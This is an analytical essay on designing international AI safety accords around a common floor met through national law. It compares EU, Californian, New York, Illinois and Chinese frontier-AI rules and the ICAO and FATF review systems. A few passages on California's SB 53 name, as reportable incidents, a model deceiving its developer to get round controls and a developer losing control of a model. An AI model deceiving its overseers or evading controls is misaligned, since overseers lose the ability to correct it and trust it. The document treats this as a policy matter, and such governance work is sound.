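# Whether letting national laws count toward a common floor brings more states into AI safety accords

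## What the design is and what counts as taking part

An international accord on AI safety can set the same detailed rules for every member, or it can set a minimum that each member meets through its own law. The usual argument for a minimum is that more states will join, because a government that already has a statute and a regulator can keep them. This is plausible, but no one is known to have tested it on a binding treaty about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Whether it holds also depends a good deal on what "minimum", "join" and "more" mean.

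Suppose an accord on incident reporting required every member to make developers tell a public authority within 15 days if someone died because a developer lost control of a frontier model. The European Union, which can join treaties alongside states, wants to join. Suppose also that Congress has made California's law national, and that the United States wants to join too.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of the two laws. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its results, which are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers must report infrastructure disruption within 2 days, a death within 10 days and other serious incidents within 15 days. California's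 SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier developers, instead lists particular events that developers must report: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

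Both laws meet the hypothetical minimum, so neither legislature has to amend its law. After a fatal loss of control, the EU law requires that its authority be notified within 10 days, and the Californian law requires the same within 15.

Small changes to the minimum would change the result. If it allowed only 10 days after a death, California's ordinary deadline would be too slow. If it covered a model caught deceiving its developer before anyone came to harm, California's law would pass and the EU's would mostly fail, since the EU definition requires harm to have occurred. Neither law would meet a minimum that covered stolen weights before anyone was hurt. Drafters could plausibly choose that last minimum, since *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) argues for reporting before harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm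 is likely, and no single actor can see both the danger and its effects. The acceptance of both laws therefore depends as much on where the drafters set the minimum as on the laws themselves.

A *common floor* is a standard that every member must meet and may exceed. *National implementation* means meeting that standard through a state's own laws, regulators and procedures. The *recognition test* is the procedure for deciding whether a national law meets it.

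SB 53 contains its own small recognition test, which Counsel Stack, a legal database, reproduces. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law whose reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's, if that law is also meant to address catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal law, and California treats it as compliant as long as it does. If the developer breaks the federal law, it also violates California's, and the office must withdraw the designation if the federal law stops qualifying. The clause covers only federal law, so a developer could not use it to follow the EU's rules instead, but it shows that "equivalent" can be a working legal category. Proposals for jurisdictional certification would have an international body make a similar judgement about whole countries.

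A floor sets a legal minimum but no maximum, so ambitious governments are free to go further. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a study of treaty design for AI, Villalobos and Maas note that general obligations in framework conventions usually work this way. They also warn that other governments may do only what the floor requires.

Incident reports would also be hard to compare. Under the imagined accord, the EU would collect reports of rights violations that California would not, and California would collect reports of deceptive models that the EU mostly would not. An analyst who combined the two sets could learn little about which place has more dangerous incidents. Sidhu and colleagues regard differing definitions as a source of friction because a definition determines who has which obligations. Diverging rules, or rival institutions, on the same matter are known as *fragmentation*. A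 common floor keeps national rules from falling below a shared minimum but does not remove the other differences between them.

### Five ways to write an accord

Four other designs compete with the common floor, and people often mix them up with it.

| Design | Who sets the level | Who writes the rule | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common floor with national implementation | The members together, as a minimum | Each state | Whoever runs the recognition test |
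| Uniform text | The members together, as the exact rule | The accord's drafters | National authorities, or a common body, against the one text |
| Pledge and review | Each state for itself | Each state | The other members, who can criticise a pledge but not reject it for being low |
| Mutual recognition without a floor | Each state for itself | Each state | Each state's own regulator, whose results the partner accepts |
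| Purely voluntary standards | The body that issues the standard | Any state or company that chooses to follow it | Nobody with power to reject; sometimes the followers publish reports on themselves |

The EU AI Act comes close to a *uniform text*. The law firm White & Case explains that it is a "Regulation", so most of it applies directly in every member state without needing a national law. It is a favorable example of this design, since the EU has a parliament and a court and an ordinary treaty has neither. *Pledge and review*, the design of the Paris climate agreement, has no common minimum. Each state chooses its own commitment and the others examine it. Under *mutual recognition*, states agree to accept each other's rules or test results in place of their own. This can work well between states that already trust each other's regulators, but it commits each state to rely on the other's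 tests even if they are poor.

The voluntary standards are the closest to what AI governance has mostly produced so far. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), an analysis of international AI instruments, describes the recommendations of UNESCO and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, as political commitments without legal force. The G7's code of conduct for advanced AI developers is also a voluntary standard. Since February 2025, companies have been able to publish reports on how their conduct compares with it through an OECD framework, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

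UNESCO invites states to carry out its recommendation "through legislative or other measures". This looks very much like national implementation, but nobody has the power to find a state's measures inadequate. A common floor differs from a voluntary standard or a pledge because somebody can review a member's law and decide that it falls short.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law shows how easily a treaty can leave it unclear whether national laws count. It is a binding treaty whose principles the parties put into effect through domestic law. The R Street Institute's *Five promising cybersecurity measures from the first ever international AI treaty* points out that the convention leaves personal data safeguards to each signatory's existing legal framework. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, and without a recognition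 test there is no official answer to whether its narrower laws suffice.

### Signing, ratifying, accepting, complying

*Participation* here means joining an accord, and governments can join to very different degrees. The same convention illustrates most of them.

A state can help write a treaty and then not join it. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in negotiating the convention, but *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) found none of them among its signatories as of July 2025. The paper put the number of signatory countries at 16.

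Signing comes next. A signatory should not work against the treaty's purpose, but the treaty's obligations do not yet bind it. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States all signed. A state consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, often after a vote in its legislature. This convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, before it enters into force.

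Even a state that ratifies the convention may accept only part of it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the convention gives its parties a choice over the private sector, and Villalobos and Maas list exceptions for private actors, national security, national defence and activities before deployment. These limits matter a great deal for frontier AI because private companies build most of the models, and much of the danger arises during training and testing. A government could formally be a full member while the convention left its leading developers largely unregulated.

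Complying with an accord is different from signing it, because a state may accept a duty it lacks the means to carry out. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a Beijing-based organisation, examined public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. If all 24 signed the imagined reporting accord tomorrow, the number able to honour it straight away might be closer to seven.

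A figure for participation is therefore worth little until one knows which step it counts.

### Headcount and coverage

The number of member states can be a very misleading measure of a frontier AI accord's success, because so few states host the activity it covers.

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) state in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that companies in the United States and China build most of the most capable models. The twenty jurisdictions they cover, including the EU, hosted no frontier developer as of 30 July 2026. Singapore, the EU and 19 other countries backed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a political statement from September 2026, as reported in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The United States and China did not back it.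 The number of backers is respectable, but they account for a small share of frontier AI development. So do the nine governments that signed the Paris Declaration of November 2026, which the United States and China did not sign either.

*Coverage* is the share of the regulated activity, here frontier AI development, that takes place inside member states. In a hypothetical case, country A does 60% of the world's frontier development, country B does 35%, and ten others share the remaining 5%. An accord among the ten would have five times as many members as one between A and B, but its coverage would be 5% rather than 95%. If A and B stayed outside, they would be *holdouts*, meaning non-member states whose membership matters to the accord.

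Coverage is hard to measure because it depends on where one draws the frontier. Schwab and colleagues use California's threshold, a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and assign each model to the country where its developer has its headquarters. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere fall below that threshold on estimated compute, so a somewhat lower one could add two more countries. The World Internet Conference defines the frontier by capability and sets no compute threshold, which may well be wiser but makes coverage harder to calculate. Any figure can also go out of date when a single new developer reaches the frontier.

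It may also understate what importing states can do. A country without a frontier developer still has customers, and it can set conditions for selling to them. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views of how far such conditions reach. On the first, a company can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the documents, so strict rules in one market need not change anything in another. On the second, the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and making a separate model for each market costs too much, so companies that sign the code end up following it worldwide. The first view looks stronger for incident reporting, because a developer can send reports to the authorities that require them and to no others.

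An accord's subject also affects which states it needs. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) lists the United States, the countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI, and China as the participants for baseline safety standards, such as incident response plans. It reserves worldwide participation for matters such as interface standards, which are meant to be widely used. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that agreement "among frontier AI states at least" may help bring states in. For a safety floor, one additional member with a large frontier industry can therefore outweigh a dozen without one, though the dozen may matter for legitimacy and for markets.

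### What would count as evidence

The claim is comparative. It holds if an accord with a common floor attracts more members, or weightier ones, than the same accord would have attracted with a uniform text *at the same level of strictness*. Write P for participation, measured by headcount or by coverage, and s for strictness. The claim is then

P(common floor, s) > P(uniform text, s).

To isolate the effect of flexibility, we have to compare a common floor with a uniform text that is equally strict. Real treaties rarely allow this comparison, and we can learn very little about flexibility from a treaty that is both flexible and weak. Suppose a floor requiring incident reports within 15 days draws 40 members, and a uniform text requiring them within 72 hours draws 12. If a uniform text with a 15-day deadline would have drawn 35, the design accounts for five of the 28 extra members and the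 longer deadline for the other 23.

A fair comparison of accords uses what the accepted laws require of developers in practice. If the recognition test accepts laws that fall short of the floor, the accord is less strict than it appears on paper, and some members have joined on easier terms than the text sets.

States also stay out of treaties for reasons unrelated to who writes the detailed rules. Villalobos and Maas cite the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which the Council of Europe also negotiated. Brazil stayed out until 2022 and India had still not signed when they wrote, partly because neither had been involved in the negotiations. Admission rules also matter, since a state outside the Council of Europe AI convention's original group needs the unanimous consent of the parties to join. A comparison of two treaties that ignores these factors could easily attribute a difference in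 membership to the wrong feature.

A uniform text could even do better. A small government with few specialists might prefer to copy a finished rule rather than write its own legislation to meet a minimum and then defend that legislation before examiners.

Accords also differ in *depth*, which is how far they make states do more than they would have done without them. In the opening example, the EU and the United States join and change nothing. That counts as participation, and as very high coverage if China joins too, but the depth is zero for those two members. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the relevant provisions in their twenty jurisdictions were in binding law, and that no jurisdiction outside the EU had a binding duty on model developers to have their models evaluated. A floor that included such a duty would require new law from every other jurisdiction in the sample,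 which would also give each of them a reason to stay out. An increase in members is therefore informative only if we also know how demanding the floor was when they joined.

The strongest evidence would be a state that refused a uniform text because of the procedures it prescribed, then joined an equally strict accord on the same subject that let its own procedures count. The next best evidence would be a comparison of many treaties, with strictness measured separately from design. Signatures on a voluntary declaration, however many, are not evidence for the claim, because the signatories had no floor to meet.

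## What goes into a common floor

Drafters of a common floor have to decide which developers and models it covers, whether it prescribes procedures or results, how strict it is, and how members can change it.

### Which developers and models

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier developers. New York and Illinois use California's threshold of 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. All three laws also single out "large" frontier developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

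California's law, reproduced in full in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents. Its civil penalties and its requirement to write a safety framework apply only to large developers, those above a revenue threshold. A start-up with billions in investment and little revenue could lose control of a frontier model, fail to report the deaths that followed, and owe no civil penalty under SB 53. If a floor required an *enforceable* reporting duty for every frontier developer, California's law would not meet it.

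The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. EU law would therefore satisfy a floor set at 10^26, because it covers every model above that line, while the state laws would fail a floor set at 10^25. An exemption can also make a law fall short of the floor. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state, so New York would fail a floor with no research exception, even if no university there ever trained a frontier model.

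Drafters also have to decide whether the floor should cover models that a company uses only in-house. Large developers in the three states must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services for the public and exempt development that never reaches the public. A floor that covered internal use would be safer, but China's rules would not meet it.

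### Procedures or results

The state laws mostly prescribe procedures. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must address, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors and the security of model weights. California and New York use nearly the same list. None of the three sets a maximum level of risk, but all penalise a developer that breaks its own framework, so a company that promises little can comply more easily than one that promises more.

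A floor on results would instead set a limit, for instance that no developer may release a model able to give expert-level help with a biological weapon. This is closer to what people want from an accord, and it would let each state choose its own procedures. But results are hard to measure. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines a blueprint for US federal law that OpenAI, a frontier developer, published in June 2026. She points out that there is no accepted measure of loss of control or of recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing more of the work of developing their own successors). Even for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, agreed evaluation methods are lacking. Two honest regulators could therefore test the same model and reach opposite conclusions on whether it met the floor.

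Proposals that require the same procedure can differ in what the government may do with the result. OpenAI's blueprint would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, to evaluate frontier models before release, but CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. Khan contrasts this with a framework from Anthropic, a rival developer, under which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. An accord could require "evaluation before release" and accept both systems, although only Anthropic's would let the government keep a dangerous model off the market.

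### How strict

Deadlines are the easiest part of strictness to compare, but they can mislead because they start running at different moments. California allows 15 days from "discovering" an incident. New York allows 72 hours from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company that investigates for a month before reaching a firm conclusion has clearly broken New York's rule but could argue that it has complied with California's.

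The framework duties differ in a similar way. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Whether the difference in wording matters will depend on how the two states enforce these duties.

### The laws side by side

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets deadlines in days for those reports, and developers may sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but it doesn't set a fixed number of days for reporting.

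China has no close counterpart to the state laws. Its nearest rules are the 2023 measures on generative AI services and the 2025 measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which cover network operators in general.

| | EU AI Act with Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Nearest Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of effect | August 2025 for new models; fines from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for most duties; 1 January 2028 for framework and audit | August 2023 (generative AI services); November 2025 (cybersecurity incidents) |
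| Published safety framework | Code: full framework to the EU's AI Office; public summary only where necessary | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers | No; some public services need a security assessment and a filing with the authorities |
| Incident-reporting deadline | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 10 after a death | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | For more serious cybersecurity incidents, 4 hours for most operators and 1 hour for critical infrastructure |
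| Independent audit | No yearly audit; Code: outside evaluation of models, with exceptions | No | No | Yes, every year, for large developers | No audit of frontier AI safety |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, under the EU's general directive, from August 2026 | Yes, for staff who handle these risks | None in the Act | Yes | None specific to AI developers |
| Penalties | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Warnings, correction orders and suspension of service; fines under other laws |

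The Illinois penalties come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the state's protections for whistleblowers. Wilson Sonsini explains that the Illinois law takes effect in two stages. Illinois would therefore fall short of any floor that includes a framework duty during 2027, then meet it in 2028 without amending its law.

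The Act has no whistleblower protections, but New York's general labour law protects employees who report a substantial danger to public health or safety. New York's position would therefore depend on whether the floor required a provision written for AI or accepted a general one.

The Illinois audit is the most demanding item in the table, and it has real safeguards. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, payment cannot depend on the findings, and the auditor can read unredacted versions of documents the developer published with redactions. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's framework and transparency rules. Khan objects to a similar audit in OpenAI's blueprint because it tests a company against a framework the company wrote itself. The objection also applies to the Illinois audit, because an auditor could truthfully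 report full compliance with a weak framework.

### The floor that all of them meet

Take a fatal loss of control as the test case. A law with a deadline of *d* days meets a floor with a deadline of *D* days when *d* ≤ *D*. The tightest deadline that every law can meet is therefore the longest one that any of them contains:

D = max(15, 10, 3, 3) = 15 days,

for California, the EU under its Code, New York and Illinois in that order. China's four-hour limit is far shorter, but it applies only if the event also counts as a cybersecurity incident.

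In the other rows, too, the weakest entry sets the floor. The floor leaves out a published framework and whistleblower protection because China's rules lack them, and a yearly audit because only Illinois's law requires one. All five laws include some power to penalise. The floor they already meet is roughly that a company offering a frontier model to the public must tell an authority within 15 days about a fatal loss of control that is also a serious cybersecurity incident, and the authority can punish a large company that fails to do so.

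This common floor covers very little. It omits safety frameworks, audits, whistleblowers, models in internal use, and any danger noticed before it kills someone. It also cannot have any depth, because we derived it from what the five laws already require.

Leaving China out allows a somewhat stronger common floor. The EU and the three states could also meet a duty to write a safety framework and let a regulator see it, if the examiner counts the EU's Code as part of its law. A duty to publish the framework would be a problem for the EU, because the Code's signatories send the full framework to the AI Office and may publish only a summary, or nothing.

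### The stricter floor that most of them meet

If the floor included every duty that most of the five laws in the table contain, only Illinois would meet it. Three of the laws require a published framework, three require a report within 10 days of a fatal loss of control, and three protect whistleblowers in terms that clearly cover frontier developers. California fails on the deadline, New York on whistleblowers, the EU on publication, and China on all three.

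The drafters therefore have to choose among whole packages. At least three have a majority among the national laws, and each leaves out different states.

| Floor | Laws that meet it | Laws that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework, report within 15 days, penalties | California, New York, Illinois | EU, China |
| Framework open to a regulator, report within 10 days, penalties | EU, New York, Illinois | California, China |
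| Framework open to a regulator, report within 15 days, penalties, whistleblower protection | EU, California, Illinois | New York, China |

The package with the published framework is probably the worst of the three choices for an international accord, although it is the most obvious candidate because the laws that meet it are so alike. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes California, New York and Illinois as using "the same core regulatory template". But these states are parts of one country, which would join once, and only after Congress had passed a national law or found some way to rely on the states. The other two packages already suit the EU, and a federal law modelled on Illinois's would bring in the United States as well.

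None of the three packages includes the yearly audit or limits how dangerous a model may be. The package with the 10-day reporting deadline does not protect whistleblowers, and the one that does allows California's slower reporting.

OpenAI describes the common ground more broadly. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, proposes that states align on three core elements: a safety framework with published risk assessments, incident reporting, and independent audits. The three states share the first two, but the audits come from Illinois alone, as he acknowledges. He leaves whistleblower protection off the list, although he includes it among the requirements for a federal law.

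The three US state laws share a compute threshold, a revenue threshold and a definition of catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident). Khan therefore goes too far when she writes that the existing building blocks "do not share definitions, thresholds, or reporting formats", although this is true of the whole collection she has in mind, which includes voluntary commitments, the EU's Code and CAISI's work. The hard drafting problem is reconciling the American template with everyone else's rules.

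### OpenAI's proposal for common standards

On 21 September 2026 OpenAI proposed that the United States lead other countries in developing technical standards for frontier AI. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the work would run through CAISI and national industry bodies. It would build on a network of AI safety institutes in ten countries, not including China: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

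The standards could cover how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, including how much of a company's research runs without people. They could specify which automated research processes should trigger immediate human review. They could also give countries a shared way to classify, track and report incidents, with common severity levels.

OpenAI says explicitly that these would not be licences, approval requirements or mandatory reviews before release. Each government would choose "whether and how" to write them into its own law. The proposal does not yet amount to a floor, because a government could take part in the work, adopt nothing and still be in good standing.

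If the institutes agreed on five levels for the severity scale and placed a fatal loss of control at level 4, regulators in Tokyo and London could use the same words for the same event. That would help because incident reports are hard to compare. But no developer would yet have to report a level 4 incident to anyone. To turn the scale into a floor, an accord would need to add a minimum requirement, such as "each member shall require developers to report any incident at level 3 or above within 15 days". It would also need a recognition test.

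The proposal is also weaker than OpenAI's own plan for the United States. The June blueprint included a mandatory evaluation before release, while the September standards include no mandatory review. The two are compatible, since a government could add the evaluation through its own law. Still, OpenAI has proposed an international layer with no compulsion, and it has an interest in the matter because it would have to obey the rules. In a separate September statement, OpenAI says it will advocate for compatible international approaches to deciding when development "should slow or stop". Those approaches would come much closer to a floor on results if governments made them binding.

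The standards are still useful, because a floor on results requires agreed measurements and someone has to develop them. Khan's main worry about the June blueprint is that Congress might displace the state laws before the evaluation methods meant to replace them exist. An accord could make the same mistake by requiring members to keep "loss-of-control risk" below a standard that no institute has finished writing. Until the methods exist, the accord would be safer with duties that regulators can already check, such as deadlines and published documents.

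### Changing the floor later

Any floor written today will soon be out of date, so the rules for changing it matter nearly as much as its first version. California and New York also differ in how they can update their rules. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York's new office can adopt regulations itself and may consider additional reporting requirements. If an accord raised its floor, New York could perhaps follow by regulation, but California would need a new statute.

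Khan warns that a body that keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with, which in AI means the companies. Public consultation and a duty to give reasons reduce this danger, but they take time.

The usual international device is a *framework convention* followed by *protocols*. States first agree on a treaty that sets objectives, broad duties and permanent institutions, typically a regular conference of the parties and a secretariat. They then fill in the detail by negotiating further treaties, called protocols. Villalobos and Maas see an advantage in this for AI, because states can postpone specific rules until they know more about what the systems can do. A treaty that was detailed from the start might lock in an early mistake for decades, because multilateral treaties are hard to amend.

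The drawback is that protocols can take many years to follow. The UN climate convention entered into force in 1994, the Kyoto Protocol 11 years later, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after the convention. The two protocols to the biodiversity convention took 10 and 21 years. The ozone regime was much quicker, and its Montreal Protocol entered into force only four months after the Vienna Convention. By comparison, Illinois's frontier AI law was signed about nine months after California's. An AI protocol that took ten years might well regulate technology that was no longer being built.

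Villalobos and Maas recommend a hybrid convention, with specific, binding duties where states already agree and vaguer ones elsewhere. It would also list the protocols that members must negotiate, possibly with time limits. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste followed part of this pattern. It set detailed rules on transport from the start and left liability for later.

### The lowest common denominator

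The standard objection to all this is that consensus drags a floor down to whatever the least willing member will tolerate. If each state *i* accepts a floor no stricter than *s*ᵢ, and every state has a veto, the result is

s = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ).

Suppose five states would accept strictness levels of at most 2, 5, 6, 7 and 8. They agree on 2, which is less strict than four of them wanted. The floor derived from the five laws above shows how low a common floor can be.

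Defenders of the design reply that the floor can rise in steps. The five states could begin at level 2, and the four willing ones could then add a protocol at level 5. This would give those four a binding commitment they would not otherwise have, but the floor for the whole group would still be 2. The protocol would be a second, smaller accord, and how many states would join it is part of the wider question of why states join at all. Villalobos and Maas note a related risk that states ratify different protocols and the regime loses its coherence.

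The American states offer some evidence for both sides. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The milder SB 53 became law a year later. New York then adopted a 72-hour deadline and Illinois added an audit requirement, so a modest start did not prevent stricter laws. Yet California's deadline is still 15 days, so the minimum across the three states has not moved.

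New York's history is more worrying. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before that version took effect, the state replaced it with a text close to California's, which dropped the prohibition and cut the penalties to a tenth. Lobbying may explain the change as well as any pull towards a shared template does. Either way, New York gave up a limit on results as its law came into line with California's, although a common floor would not have required this.

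So raising the floor in steps works only if the accord contains something that moves the least willing members. A voting rule might do this. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the decision binds those who voted against. An AI accord could begin with 15-day reporting and penalties, let its conference shorten the deadline by a similar vote, and oblige members to negotiate a protocol on audits within two years. Members could then veto the first version of the floor and any new subjects, but not every later improvement. Some governments would presumably hesitate to join an accord that could outvote them.

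## How a national law is judged to meet the floor

If a floor requires developers to report a fatal loss of control within 15 days, an examiner can easily check whether a national statute sets that deadline. But the authority named in the statute may have no technical staff, no access to developers' records and no history of fining anyone. Whether such a law counts toward the floor depends on who decides and what evidence they may demand.

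In civil aviation, states declare where their rules depart from the common standard and then let in outside auditors. On money laundering, governments examine one another. In data protection, the EU decides by itself which foreign laws are good enough. For frontier AI, one proposal would create an international body to certify states, and a small clause in Californian law already lets one jurisdiction's rules stand in for another's.

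### Civil aviation: declaration and audit

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the UN agency for air transport, with 193 member states. Under Article 37 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, members work towards uniform rules and ICAO adopts the standards. Article 38 lets a member depart from them. ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices* (2013) restates the condition that a state must notify ICAO immediately if it finds a standard impractical or thinks it needs a different rule.

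A state can therefore fall below one of the treaty's minimum standards and remain a member in good standing, provided it discloses this. The pressure to comply comes from other members, because Article 33 obliges them to accept a foreign licence or airworthiness certificate only if the rules behind it are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that China has written this condition into its own aviation law.

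Self-declaration has worked badly, even though nearly all states take part. By 2024, 188 states had notified differences electronically, according to ICAO's *USOAP CMA Workshop* (2024). But an ICAO manual, as summarised by GlobalSpec, a reseller of technical standards, found that over 70% of states had no effective system for identifying their differences. The 2013 paper attributes the problem to frequent amendments, too few staff and standards that states interpret differently. It adds that performance-based standards are especially hard to interpret because they do not say how to comply, so a floor defined by results could have the same problem. ICAO was also slow, in some cases taking an average of 22 months to publish the differences that states had notified.

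The audits, which began in 1999, make up for some of this. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* lists eight elements of a national oversight system. Five of them are the foundations: an aviation law, detailed regulations, a funded agency, qualified staff, and technical guidance. The other three are licensing, continuing surveillance, and the resolution of safety problems, including by enforcement. Auditors work through standard questions, and the state has to produce evidence for each answer. If it cannot, the auditors mark the answer unsatisfactory. The score is then

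effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100%.

The worldwide average reached 69% in 2025, ICAO announced in July 2026. The most detailed breakdown is a year older. In a paper for its Assembly, ICAO (2025) put the average at 67.71% at the end of 2024, with 133 of the 187 audited states scoring 60% or more. (The foreword to the audit report gives 68.67% for the same three years, so the decimals do not deserve much trust.)

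A state with a poor result must draw up a plan to correct it, and ICAO later checks the corrections. The most serious finding is a "significant safety concern", which ICAO shares with every member. ICAO's *USOAP Results* page explains that this finding means the state is not supervising its industry well enough, though not necessarily that any particular airline is unsafe. At the end of 2024, nine such concerns were open, in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe.

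National regulators, not ICAO, have the power to ground flights, and they may reach their own view. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs a separate programme to assess whether foreign authorities meet ICAO's standards, and it can bar airlines from countries whose authorities do not. Britain stopped flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el Sheikh in 2015 after a Russian charter flight from there crashed. Trager and colleagues describe this as a bilateral decision embedded in an international framework, which other governments could consider when making their own decisions.

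The audits' main weakness is that they are slow. ICAO carried out 36 full audits between 2022 and 2024. At that rate it would need more than 15 years to audit 187 states, although it also runs narrower audits and missions to validate corrections. Old results can mislead badly in the meantime. Of the 42 full and narrower audits in those years, 25 raised a state's score, by 11 points on average, and 17 lowered it, by 17 points on average. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), a newsletter from the audit programme, mentions the option of a time limit on old results, but nobody has yet taken a formal decision on it.

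States can also postpone audits. In 2025 there were 20 audit activities and seven postponements. The audit manual now allows ICAO to respond by formally demanding information and, if the state still resists, by issuing a significant safety concern. This seems right, because if auditors had to wait for an invitation, they would reach the weakest regulators last.

### Money laundering: governments examine each other

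The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that the G7 founded in 1989. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to follow its 40 recommendations on money laundering and terrorist financing, mostly through similar regional bodies. No treaty underlies the recommendations, and countries write their own laws to meet them, so FATF is perhaps the closest working parallel to a common floor with national implementation.

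A country under review submits its laws and regulations, then evidence that they work, such as prosecutions, confiscated assets and the results of bank inspections. A team of mostly officials from other governments studies the material, visits the country for about two weeks and drafts a report. The country can contest the draft. The members then debate the report in a plenary meeting, adopt it by consensus and publish it.

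FATF rates a country's laws and their results separately. For each recommendation, the team rates the country's law compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. It also rates how well the system achieves 11 "immediate outcomes", from high to low. Anyone can therefore see when a country's laws rate well but achieve little.

A country with bad marks gets about a year to improve. If it does too little, FATF may put it on a public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, known as the grey list, with an agreed action plan and deadlines. The black list is for the worst cases, and FATF asks all countries to treat business with countries on it as high-risk. As of October 2025, the black list held North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. That month, FATF took Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa off the grey list.

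There is decent evidence that FATF's lists have effects. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found that listed countries were more likely to make terrorist financing a crime in line with FATF's standard. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper covering 89 emerging and developing economies, estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Some of this very large fall may have other causes, because countries are often listed when their institutions are already in trouble, although Kida and Paetzold tried to control for this. Neither result shows that listing reduced money laundering.

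In a 2022 review of its own standards, FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented its recommendations, but 97% of the 120 countries assessed had low or moderate ratings for preventing money laundering and terrorist financing in the private sector. FATF's lists seem much more effective at getting countries to pass laws than at preventing these crimes.

Politics can also influence peer review. Governments judge both rivals and friends, and they know that they will be judged in turn. Pakistan was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022, and India's foreign minister said in 2021 that his government's efforts had helped to keep it there. Pakistan's controls had real gaps, so the listing may have been correct, but a claim like that makes it easy for a listed country to dismiss the verdict. The need for consensus can also protect a powerful country. FATF suspended Russia's membership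 in 2023, but by late 2025 its members had not agreed to Ukraine's repeated requests to blacklist Russia.

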